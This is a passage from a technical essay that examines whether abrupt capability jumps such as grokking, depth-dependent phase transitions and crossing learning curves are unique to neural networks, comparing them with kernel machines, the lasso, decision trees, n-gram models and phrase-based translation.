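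Miller and colleagues' linear regression needed a contrived set-up to grok: two training examples, one useful feature, three distracting ones, and starting weights of 0.0005 on the useful feature and 0.9 on each of the others. It fitted its two examples within about 20 passes, but took more than 1,000 to do nearly as well on new ones. Neither method grokked without a penalty on complexity. The researchers therefore suggest that a model groks when a complicated solution is easy to reach from its starting point and a penalty then slowly pulls it towards a simpler one. This explanation isn't specific to neural networks. But the researchers also count gradual improvement as grokking, so their results are better evidence that the improvement comes late than that it is sudden.

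Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, needed neither contrived weights nor a penalty. Their linear model learns to imitate a linear teacher by gradient descent, and counts an answer as correct if its squared error is below a small cut-off. Let λ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. When λ is below 1, the test loss late in training is approximately

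training loss / (1 − √λ)².

Both losses shrink towards zero, but the test loss is always behind and crosses the cut-off later. The delay is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²),

where η is the learning rate. With 1,000 inputs, going from 2,000 training examples to 1,111 makes the delay almost 80 times longer. It grows without limit as λ approaches 1, which is the interpolation threshold, where Krogh and Hertz had found that training slows down in the same way.

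Levi and colleagues say that this jump is an artefact of how they define accuracy. The loss falls smoothly, and nothing special happens to the model when the loss crosses the cut-off. The RFM's jump is different because its test loss stays flat and then drops. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues more generally that similar learning curves can have different causes. In its simple model, a learner can find the useful feature and still predict badly because of leftover weight on irrelevant ones.

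*To Grok Grokking* (2026) extends the theory to ridge regression, proving that it can grok. Some of the simplest methods in statistics can therefore show a delay between fitting the data and generalising.

### Training time and scale

RFM iterations measure training time, so the jump after about eight iterations doesn't imply a jump with more data or parameters.

Mallinar and colleagues separately varied the amount of data, running RFMs on different fractions of the addition table for modulus 97. They ran each for 30 iterations, by which time the results had stopped changing. Accuracy rose fairly sharply at about 25% of the table, but the test loss improved gradually, with no visible threshold. They accept that this jump in accuracy may therefore be the kind of mirage that Schaeffer and colleagues described, even though the jump over iterations is not.

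In neural networks, the amount of data needed is hard to separate from the training time. Power and colleagues trained a network on part of a table of permutations and found that, between 30% and 25% of the entries, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training five to eight times longer. As with the Pythia models, stopping every run after the same number of steps can turn a difference in learning time into a threshold, in this case in the amount of data.

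Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappears, but the drop in loss is still sudden, with training and test loss falling together. This matters for large language models because GPT-3, for example, had probably not fitted its training text exactly when it learned to add. If so, it can't have grokked in the usual sense, but a mechanism could still have formed gradually inside it before its accuracy rose.

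The effect of parameter count is harder to test without a neural network. A kernel machine corresponds to an infinitely wide network, so Mallinar and colleagues had no width to vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats size-dependent grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, and cites earlier work in which Transformers grokked modular division as their size varied. There is no corresponding experiment with RFMs.

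### Feature learning as the dividing line

The RFM grokked without a neural network, so grokking may require feature learning instead, but that depends on what counts as grokking. If any long delay before generalisation counts, feature learning isn't necessary, because Levi and colleagues' linear model generalises late without changing how it represents its inputs. If the test loss must also stay flat and then fall sharply, the clear examples here are neural networks and RFMs, which both learn features.

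The experiment with random stripes shows that a fixed kernel can do modular arithmetic if someone supplies a suitable representation, so that the kernel doesn't have to learn one. Feature learning matters because it lets a method find the representation from the data. On this evidence, whether a method learns features is a better predictor of jumps of this kind than whether it is a neural network.

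The RFM is arguably not an independent comparison, because its designers built it to imitate how they think neural networks learn features. Its learned transformation followed by a kernel machine resembles a hidden layer followed by the rest of a network, so one could reasonably call it a relative of neural networks. But it has no trained layers and doesn't use gradient descent, so to count the RFM as a neural network, one would have to define neural networks by their ability to learn features. The claim that only neural networks grok in this way would then be close to true by definition.

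The task itself is a bigger limitation. In most practical problems, similar inputs usually have similar answers, so a method can improve a little with every example. Modular arithmetic has one exact rule, and a model that receives the numbers as unrelated symbols gains almost nothing from a partly correct representation. Sudden improvement is therefore easier to find in modular arithmetic than in most practical problems, and these experiments are poor evidence of how common it is. The tables in them have at most a little over ten thousand entries, and an RFM that masters one can only fill in that table. The result is strong evidence against the strict version of the claim, but it provides little evidence about whether a method without a neural network could gain abilities as broad as those of a language model.

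## Depth and regularisation: a transition said to be unique to deep networks

In *Zeroth, first, and second-order phase transitions in deep neural networks*, Ziyin and Ueda (2023) repeat their claim that certain transitions are "deep-learning-unique" and support it with a proof.

The proof concerns linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums, trained with an L2 penalty. Training minimises

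average squared error + γ · (sum of all squared weights),

where γ is the strength of the penalty. If γ is large enough, the best network has all its weights at zero and gives the same answer to every input. Below some critical value of γ, the best network starts to use its input. Ziyin and Ueda proved that this change is second-order with one hidden layer and first-order with more, and that linear regression has no such change.

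γ is a setting, not a measure of scale, so even if these transitions were unique to networks, they wouldn't show that networks gain abilities suddenly as they grow.

### Reading the transitions off a simplified loss

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, give a simplified loss that covers every depth. In the simplest case, a network has one input x, one output y and a chain of n weights, which means n − 1 hidden layers. It predicts bx, where b is the product of the weights. The penalty is smallest when all the weights have the same size s, so b = s^n (taking b as positive) and the loss is

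E[x²] · s^(2n) − 2E[xy] · s^n + nγ · s² + E[y²],

where E stands for an average over the data. The second term is the benefit of using the input, and the third is the cost of the penalty.

When s is tiny, the term with the lower power of s is larger. With no hidden layer (n = 1), the benefit is proportional to s and the penalty to s², so a small weight is always better than none. With one hidden layer, both are proportional to s², and the network uses its input only if γ is below E[xy]. With two hidden layers, the benefit is proportional to s³ and the penalty still to s², so tiny weights are always worse than zero weights. The benefit exceeds the penalty only if the weights are fairly large, so the best solution jumps between zero and fairly large weights.

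The table gives the best value of b when E[x²] = 1 and E[xy] = 0.45.

| Penalty strength γ | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Ziyin and Ueda define the order of a transition by the lowest derivative of the minimum achievable loss that jumps. With one hidden layer, that loss is E[y²] − (0.45 − γ)² up to γ = 0.45 and E[y²] beyond it. Its slope falls smoothly to zero, but its second derivative jumps from −2 to 0, so the transition is second-order. With two hidden layers, the transition is first-order because the slope itself jumps from about 1.1 to 0 at γ = 0.137, where b falls from 0.225 to zero.

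A trained network with two or more hidden layers may not follow the table, because all-zero weights are a local minimum at every positive γ. Any small change to them raises the loss, so without noise a network whose weights start close enough to zero stays there, even when γ is far below 0.137. Conversely, if the two-hidden-layer network is first trained with a weak penalty and γ then rises slowly, it can keep a non-zero solution until γ reaches 0.163. Physicists call this hysteresis, and very pure water behaves similarly when it stays liquid below its freezing point.

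Networks with several inputs and outputs can have a series of these transitions. Ladewig and colleagues give an example in which three independent patterns, with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, link inputs to outputs. With one hidden layer, the network learns each pattern as γ falls below that pattern's strength, starting with the strongest. With two hidden layers, their formula gives jumps at γ values of about 0.37, 0.18 and 0.08.

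These results are exact only when data is unlimited and the correlations among the inputs align with the patterns to be learned. With limited data, the transition occurs at a slightly different γ for each training set, so the average over many training sets changes gradually.

### The same transitions in linear regression

A short derivation shows that the second-order transition doesn't need a hidden layer. Take the network with one hidden unit, weights u and w, and no internal noise such as dropout. Its prediction depends only on the product b = uw, and

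u² + w² = (|u| − |w|)² + 2|b|.

For a given b, the sum of squares is therefore smallest when the two weights have the same size, and its smallest value is 2|b|. The best network minimises

E[(y − bx)²] + 2γ|b|.

This is the loss of the lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute value of each weight instead of its square. The lasso solution is zero exactly when γ is at least |E[xy]|, the same threshold that Ziyin and Ueda found for the network. In the example, both methods give b = 0.45 − γ until b reaches zero.

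Adding hidden units doesn't change the critical γ. With many units, b is the sum of their products, and the penalty is still at least 2γ|b|. Widening a network therefore can't take it across the transition.

The first-order transition also has a linear counterpart. For three weights with product b, the smallest sum of squares is 3|b|^(2/3). Linear regression with the penalty 3γ|b|^(2/3) has the same best solutions as the network with two hidden layers, so its best solution jumps from 0.225 to zero at the same γ.

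Statisticians knew about this equivalence before the transition was said to be unique to deep networks. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Yves Grandvalet, though they say his version was only approximate. In *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, Hoff (2016) proved it for linear regression with any number of inputs. He replaced each weight b with a product of K factors and showed that an L2 penalty on the factors amounts to a penalty on |b|^(2/K). One factor gives ridge regression, two give the lasso, and three give a penalty on |b|^(2/3).

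Hoff wanted an easier way to compute the lasso. If one set of factors is fixed, finding the other is an ordinary ridge regression, so he solved for each set in turn, repeatedly. On 100 simulated data sets with 150 examples and 100 inputs, his answers differed from those of two other lasso methods by less than 0.001%.

In *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025), Kolb, Weber and colleagues extended the result to any model with adjustable weights, including non-linear networks. They proved that the factored problem and the one with the changed penalty have the same local minima as well as the same best solutions.

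The equivalence also appears in work by Ziyin, one of the researchers who made the uniqueness claim. Ziyin and Wang proved that the lasso loss and its two-factor version have matching minima. They also covered a single factor that multiplies a whole group of weights, as in a hidden unit with several inputs. This gives the group lasso, which sets all the weights in a group to zero together. For several outputs, Ladewig and colleagues connect one-hidden-layer networks to the nuclear norm, an established penalty on matrices. They note that the shrinking it causes is a special case of their phase transitions.

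### What remains of the claim

Ziyin and Ueda are right that, with an L2 penalty, adding hidden layers produces a transition that linear regression doesn't show. But a linear model shows the same transition if the L2 penalty is replaced with the L1 penalty used in the lasso. In the example, the best solutions of the one-hidden-layer network and the lasso make identical predictions at every γ.

The lasso's threshold comes from the sharp corner of |b| at zero, whereas the network gets one from a smooth error and a smooth penalty. This explains why an ordinary penalty on squared weights can switch off a whole feature. It doesn't make the transition unique to networks, because Hoff's factored regression, which came out of statistics, is also built from smooth parts. Calling that regression a small neural network would save the claim of uniqueness only by changing what counts as a network.

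The equivalence covers the best solutions but not how training reaches them. At exactly γ = 0.45, gradual training shrinks the network's b roughly in proportion to 1/time, while gradual training on the lasso itself shrinks it exponentially. In Ziyin and Wang's experiments, gradient descent on the factored version reached the exact lasso solution, but gradient descent on the lasso itself never set any weights exactly to zero. Kolb and colleagues found that ordinary starting values failed with more than two factors, partly because some weights started so close to zero that they never moved.

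It is less clear what happens in non-linear networks. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes Ziyin and Ueda's results as extending to these networks only near the transition. Ladewig and colleagues studied non-linear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. With strong penalties, accuracy and the number of patterns in use changed together in distinct jumps, much as in linear networks. Below a γ of about 0.02, the strengths of the patterns no longer appeared suddenly, and the linear theory no longer described the networks' behaviour. Networks might have transitions in this range with no counterpart in a penalised linear model, but the existing proofs don't cover them.

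### Turning a penalty threshold into a threshold in scale

The lasso has a threshold in the amount of data under one common convention, used by Hoff, which sums the squared errors of all the examples instead of averaging them. If the penalty stays at 2Γ|b| while the number of examples D grows, summing is equivalent to averaging the errors and using γ = Γ/D, so more data weakens the penalty.

Suppose Γ = 450 in the earlier example. The weight stays at zero up to about 1,000 examples and then rises, reaching 0.225 at 2,000 and 0.405 at 10,000. With the three-factor penalty, 3Γ|b|^(2/3), it stays at zero up to about 3,300 examples and then jumps to 0.225. Random variation between training sets would blur these thresholds. The procedure does produce them, but they disappear if the penalty is added to the average error rather than the total, so they are weak evidence of how much data the task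 itself requires.

Adding layers can also take a network across the threshold at a fixed γ. By Ladewig and colleagues' formula, the critical γ in the example is 0.45 with one hidden layer, 0.137 with two, 0.082 with three and 0.024 with nine. At γ = 0.1, the best network uses its input if it has one or two hidden layers, but not if it has three or more. This is a threshold change with the number of layers, but it runs opposite to the practical version of the claim, because adding a layer removes an ability. Part of the effect comes from penalising every layer at full strength. Dividing γ by the number of layers, as Hoff does with his factors, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

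### Networks up to 1,024 layers deep

The best evidence that extra layers can bring new abilities comes from simulated robots. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. The programs controlled four-legged "ants", humanoids and robot arms, and had to reach assigned goals without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards.

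Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic and an actor. The critic learns to predict whether a situation and a later goal came from the same attempt. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. Networks for such tasks usually have 2 to 5 layers. The researchers started with 4 and went up to 64 on most tasks. To keep the deep networks trainable, they used established techniques such as residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.

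Performance often jumped at a particular depth: 8 layers on a large maze for the ant, and 64 on the humanoid's U-shaped maze, with further gains at 256 and 1,024. Deeper networks did 2 to 5 times better than 4-layer networks on arm tasks, more than 20 times better in some long mazes and more than 50 times better on humanoid tasks. Ratios this large are partly due to the shallow networks scoring close to zero.

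The humanoid's behaviour also changed with depth. With a 4-layer network it fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 layers it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, humanoids with 64-layer networks struggled at the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, some learned to fold forward and launch themselves over the wall, and others sat on top of it and wriggled across.

The scoring rule alone can't easily explain these observations, but it may have made the jumps sharper. The score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal, so a robot that got most of the way through a maze scored the same as one that never moved. Each tested depth was also at least double the one before, so a jump at one layer would look the same as a steady rise over dozens of layers.

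Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. On all three tasks where the researchers compared them, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than the widest 4-layer network, which had 2,048 units per layer. By their count, the wide network had about 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer had only about 2 million. A plot against parameter count would therefore show large networks doing worse than small ones.

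Ziyin and Ueda's theory doesn't explain these jumps, because Wang and colleagues varied depth rather than a penalty and used non-linear networks. Residual connections also remove the trap at zero, since a block whose weights are all zero still passes its input along unchanged.

A better explanation takes into account that these programs collect their own training data. In an experiment that separated data collection from learning, one network, the collector, explored while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its records. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped both in gathering more varied experience and in learning from it.

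The two effects can reinforce each other. A slightly better network explores further, which gives it better data and improves it again. This feedback could turn a modest difference between networks into a large difference in scores. It doesn't obviously require a neural network, since it could occur in any learner that collects its own data. Wang and colleagues' experiments with fixed data sets support this explanation. They found little evidence that depth helped in those experiments, and 4-layer networks often did best.

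Feedback probably isn't the whole explanation, since the deep learner's advantage with shared data shows that depth also changed what a network could learn. In one maze, a 4-layer critic seemed to measure progress by straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while a 64-layer critic had learned the route around it. The learning method also mattered. Three methods that learn by repeatedly updating their own predictions of future reward did no better, or did worse, with more than 4 layers, so depth alone is not enough to produce the jumps.

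### What depth could mean without a neural network

Wang and colleagues compared neural networks only with other neural networks, and it isn't obvious what else they could have used, because a linear model or a standard kernel machine has no layers to add. The closest mathematical match to depth is Hoff's number of factors. One factor gives no transition, two give a second-order transition and three give a first-order one, which is the same sequence as in the networks. But extra factors change only the penalty and don't let the model represent anything new, because a product of ten factors is still a single weight.

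The depth of a decision tree, which is the number of tests it can apply in a row, is a better counterpart because it does change what the model can represent. Suppose a tree has to determine whether an odd number of five random bits are 1. As in the bit task that Baherwani and colleagues used with Transformers, a prediction made without one of the relevant bits is no better than a guess. The best achievable accuracy is therefore 50% at depths of one to four and 100% at five.

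This sharp threshold with model size occurs in a method that isn't a neural network, and the penalty doesn't cause it. This result is also much narrower than what Wang and colleagues found. Each path through the tree handles a single combination of bits, so the tree needs 32 answers for five bits and about a million for twenty. A deep network can reuse each layer's results many times in the next. For example, it can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results, and so on, which takes about five rounds and a few dozen units for twenty bits.

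Boosting doesn't provide this kind of reuse either, because each new tree normally takes the original inputs, not the outputs of earlier trees. A fairer comparison would stack trees in layers, with each layer working on the previous layer's outputs. Testing such a system on the humanoid maze would help show whether the jumps require a neural network or only many computation steps that build on one another.

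## How model classes compare when the data grow

The practical version of the claim concerns both broad new abilities and overtaking other methods. Overtaking can happen when two smooth learning curves cross.

### How smooth curves produce a reversal

Suppose method A has an error of 0.5n^(−0.1) after n training examples, and method B has an error of 5n^(−0.3). A starts with the lower error, but B's error falls faster. The two are equal when n^0.2 = 10, or at 100,000 examples.

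| Training examples | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Neither method has a threshold, but the best choice of method changes abruptly. A has the lower error with 80,000 examples (0.162 against 0.169), and B has the lower error with 125,000 (0.148 against 0.155). The errors differ by less than 0.01 at both sizes, which the ranking alone doesn't show. The gap becomes important with more data, since A needs 100 billion examples to match B's error at ten million.

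The lower of the two errors has a kink where their curves cross, as in a first-order transition, but here a developer switches between methods instead of one model switching between solutions.

Such crossings also occur between methods that aren't neural networks. Viering and Loog trace research on them to the 1970s. In one comparison, the curves of logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 data sets, with logistic regression better on small samples and trees better on large ones. In another, the curves of logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each input as separate evidence, crossed on 7 of 15. Some researchers have argued that learning curves don't cross, possibly because their data sets were too small to show the crossing.

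Decision trees can overtake a simpler method once there is enough data, so overtaking isn't unique to neural networks. A defender of the practical version could still say that neural networks eventually outperform other methods on language and images, which these comparisons don't address.

Crossings also make it harder to choose a method from a small sample. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested a common procedure that trains several methods on a little data, drops the worst and gives the rest more data. It almost always picked the best or second best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often with five whose curves often crossed.

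### From phrase-based to neural translation

The best-known reversal of this kind is in machine translation, where neural networks replaced the older phrase-based systems. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds of system to translate from English to Spanish, doubling the amount of training text ten times. The BLEU scores below come from a graph in Khayrallah and Koehn's (2018) talk about *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*.

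| English words in the training text | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 1.5 million | 11.9 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| 6 million | 18.2 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| 12 million | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96 million | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 193 million | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

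The neural system overtook the ordinary phrase-based one at about 15 million words, but its curve has no jump there or anywhere else. The first doubling of the data added 5.6 points, the last added 0.8, and no doubling in between added more than the first.

The neural system's score climbed steadily as the data grew sixteenfold, but a reader might have had a different impression, because the translations went from useless to fairly useful. With 0.4 million words, the system turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. With 6 million words, its translations were respectable.

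The crossing point depends heavily on what other resources each system has. The last column of the table shows a phrase-based system with a language model trained on 2 billion words of extra Spanish text. The neural system overtook it only between 96 and 193 million words, roughly ten times as much data as it needed to overtake the phrase-based system without the extra text. This comparison favours the phrase-based system, since the neural one didn't get the extra text.

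Better neural systems moved the crossing the other way, toward less data. In *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, Östling and Tiedemann (2017) found that phrase-based systems still worked best when data were scarce. But their redesigned network produced acceptable translations from only 70,000 tokens, where a standard network failed completely. Two years later, *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reported that well-tuned networks could beat phrase-based systems with far less data than researchers had previously claimed. The tuning included vocabulary size and how often training randomly dropped words. The 15-million-word crossing is therefore specific to two systems from 2017 and is not a general threshold for neural networks.

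Progress over the years was gradual too. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) says neural translation "crept closer" to phrase-based quality on research tests. Perhaps the first network to pass a state-of-the-art phrase-based system did so by 0.5 BLEU points, on English to French. Companies then switched quickly because a small lead that was likely to grow was reason enough to replace the old method, so usage changed much more abruptly than quality.

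### Whether older methods level off

In the translation experiment, the neural system and the ordinary phrase-based system both gained 0.8 points from the last doubling of the data. Koehn and Knowles also note that phrase-based systems had tended to gain a fixed number of points per doubling. The experiment is a poor match for a chart common in talks about deep learning, which shows older methods levelling off as data increase while neural networks keep improving. The chart is usually a sketch without units or data points.

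A fixed gain per doubling of the data can look like levelling off on a linear horizontal axis, because the right half of the axis covers only the last doubling. In the translation experiment, the other nine doublings would fall in the left half.

The chart is accurate for models with a fixed number of parameters. A straight-line fit can't do better than the best straight line, however many examples it has. But a neural network of fixed size also has a limit. Viering and Loog cite a study in which the loss of neural networks followed a power law only when network size and training compute grew along with the data. A fair chart would also let the older methods grow with the data, as nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees normally do.

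The evidence on decision trees is mixed. In one study that Viering and Loog describe, a power law was the best fit to a tree's learning curve on 12 of 14 data sets. In another study, one of the candidate formulas fitted well on 86 of 121 data sets. The best formula was usually an exponential approach to a fixed error, which levels off much sooner than a power law. That supports the chart, although the study judged each formula only on the data it had been fitted to, not on how well it predicted results with more data.

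### Word choice with a billion words

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) provides some of the best evidence against the chart. Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Ordinary edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task before.

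The researchers compared four simple methods: naive Bayes, a perceptron, another linear classifier called Winnow, and a program that looked up the neighbouring words in stored examples. Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, rose by roughly equal amounts each time the data grew by the same factor, up to a billion words, with no plateau or jump. The researchers measured the stored representations of two of the methods, and both grew with the data, so these weren't models of fixed size.

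For two pairs of words, the paper gives exact accuracies at both ends of the range:

| Words to choose between | Trained on a million words | Trained on a billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then, than | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| among, between | 81.8% | 90.2% |

The error fell to about a third for the first pair and about half for the second. If it followed a power law in between, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09. Viering and Loog cite a study that found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 for neural networks in translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but these simple methods weren't improving unusually slowly.

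In that study of neural networks, the exponent depended mostly on the type of task, and the network's design mainly changed the constant in front. Two power laws with the same exponent never cross, so if different model classes also shared an exponent on each task, more data alone would never reverse their ranking. A reversal like the one in translation would then need another explanation. One possibility is that a neural network with too little data does no better than guessing and hasn't yet begun to follow its power law.

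### Counting two trillion words

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained n-gram models, which count short word sequences, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models stored up to 300 billion different sequences. The largest used more training text and stored more values than GPT-3, which came 13 years later.

The n-gram models helped a phrase-based system choose fluent translations. Its output improved steadily as the data grew, with no sign of a threshold. Each doubling of news text added about 0.5 BLEU points, and each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in data adds about 5 points for news text and about 1.5 for web text.

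Brants and colleagues also compared two ways of handling word sequences that never appeared in the training data. As the data grew, a crude method they named Stupid Backoff came close to the quality of a more careful one. So more data can also make two methods nearly equal without either overtaking the other.

No one seems to have reported that these n-gram models could learn a task from examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 could. This is strong evidence that a large amount of text and a large number of stored values aren't enough to produce such abilities. It's weaker evidence that a neural network is necessary, because an n-gram model differs from GPT-3 in at least two other ways. It uses only the last few words, and it treats every word as unrelated to every other, so counting "the cat slept" many times doesn't improve its estimate for "the kitten slept".

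For a time, large amounts of data favoured n-gram models, which count short word sequences. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) describes five-gram models as a strong baseline that had challenged neural networks when training text was plentiful. Counting takes little computation, so researchers could use all the text they had, while a network took far longer to train on the same amount. Faster hardware weakened that advantage. In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015), Williams, Prasad and colleagues trained large networks on graphics processors. These networks took more computation to train than n-gram models, but they got much lower perplexities and reduced a speech recogniser's errors by 18%.

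### Filling holes in photographs

One non-neural method seems to have gained a striking ability from more data. *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (Hays and Efros, 2007) describes a program that fills a hole in a photograph, such as one left by cutting out an unwanted building. The program summarises the scene's edges and colours in a short list of numbers, searches a large collection for the photographs with the most similar lists, and pastes in a matching piece of one of them. This is a nearest-neighbour search and uses no labelled examples.

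Hays and Efros's program filled holes in pictures with parts of other photographs. Its results were "very discouraging" with a collection of ten thousand photographs, but Hays and Efros saw "a qualitative leap in performance" with a million. Their full collection had about 2.3 million. A user could choose the best of the program's 20 suggestions for each hole. When 20 people judged the finished pictures with no time limit, they mistook 37% for real photographs, compared with 10% for an earlier method that reused parts of the same picture. They recognised real photographs as real 87% of the time.

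According to Hays and Efros, the leap occurs because a match is reliable only if the two scenes' lists of numbers are almost identical, and a larger collection is more likely to contain such a match. Scenes with only moderately similar lists may have nothing in common.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one photograph in 200,000 is close enough to a given scene. The chance of finding at least one match is 5% with ten thousand photographs, 39% with a hundred thousand and 99% with a million. The program would go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but a test with a hundred thousand photographs would show the improvement partway. Hays and Efros didn't plot performance against the size of the collection, and their two sizes are a hundredfold apart, so the leap they found could have been a steady climb like this one. The same could be true of the jump in GPT-3's addition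 scores.

### How often ordinary learning curves are irregular

Individual cases can't show how common sudden improvements are, so researchers have built databases of learning curves. LCDB 1.0, from 2022, covered 20 methods and reported that the large majority of curves were well-behaved, meaning that more data never makes the error worse and each additional example helps less than the one before. A sudden improvement after a flat stretch breaks the second condition.

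Yan and colleagues thought this conclusion premature and built LCDB 1.1, with 28 methods, 265 data sets and four times as many training-set sizes per curve. They trained each method 25 times at each size and counted a curve as irregular only if it passed a strict statistical test. About 14% of curves were irregular, compared with 8% in the older database under the same test. The table gives the share of irregular curves for some of the methods, before and after standardising, which rescales every input to the same average and spread.

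| Method | Original inputs | Standardised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Support vector machine, bell-shaped kernel | 15.8% | 7.2% |
| Neural network | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, S-shaped kernel | 58.1% | 42.6% |

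The test allows up to 5% false alarms, so the tree methods may have almost no irregular curves. The neural network has many, but a linear classifier and a kernel machine have more. A curve can be irregular without changing suddenly. Many of the linear classifier's irregular curves have a peak in error near the interpolation threshold, and the worst kernel machine often ends with a higher error than it reached earlier.

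In the detailed results, some irregular curves show improvement that sped up without any significant rise in error, as a delayed improvement would. With the original inputs, these make up 12% of the curves for the kernel machine with a bell-shaped kernel and 7% for the neural network. With standardised inputs, the figures are 4% and 7%. Which method has more of these curves therefore depends on whether the inputs are standardised.

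Yan and colleagues found sudden drops in error, which they call phase transitions, but they show them only for the neural network. They didn't know of any earlier examples on real data sets. Their result is the closest the database comes to supporting the narrower version of the claim, but the support is weak. They picked the curves by eye and had no automatic way to search for similar drops in the other methods. Rescaling the inputs also removed the drops every time, which suggests that they came from trouble training the network rather than from a threshold in the data.

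Some of the network's other irregularities came from the software, which trains on small batches of examples. At certain training-set sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted training and raised the error.

The database is a good guide to how methods perform in ordinary use, because it covers many of them at close to their default settings. It provides little evidence about very large scale, because its data sets are tables of measurements, usually much smaller than the collections used for language or images. On such tables, many older methods are still competitive with deep learning.

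### Breadth, compute and abruptness

Neural networks' success with large data sets combines several properties that need separate evidence. One is breadth, the range of tasks a single trained model can do. No non-neural method discussed here has nearly the breadth of a large language model, and this is the strongest support for the practical version. Hays and Efros's scene matching has some breadth, since they also used it to estimate where a photograph was taken, with results up to 30 times better than chance. But that required a new collection of 6 million photographs labelled with their locations.

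Neural networks don't always work well across many kinds of text either. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based translation systems on one kind of text, such as medical documents or film subtitles, and tested them on other kinds. The phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 combinations. When trained on medical text and tested on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 BLEU and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. The neural system's output was often fluent but unrelated to the original. The breadth of later language models must therefore owe a lot to their size, their varied training text and the general task of predicting the next word.

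Methods also differ in how they can use more compute. Once an n-gram model has counted its training text, counting it again changes nothing. A developer can give a neural network more parameters or more passes through the same data. For other methods, the compute needed grows quickly with the data. A standard kernel machine compares every training example with every other, so a million examples require a table with a trillion entries. Hays and Efros's program needed about 50 minutes of processor time to search for matches to a single picture, and that time grows in proportion to the size of the collection. Neural networks may do better on large data sets partly because people had enough compute to train them on that much data, regardless of how well other methods would have done with it.

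A model can have broad abilities or use compute well without improving abruptly. The neural translation system made better use of additional data than the phrase-based system, and its score rose without a jump. The decision tree for the five-bit task improves abruptly with one more level, but it can do only that task. GPT-3 had broad abilities, but its scores rose steeply on only some tasks.
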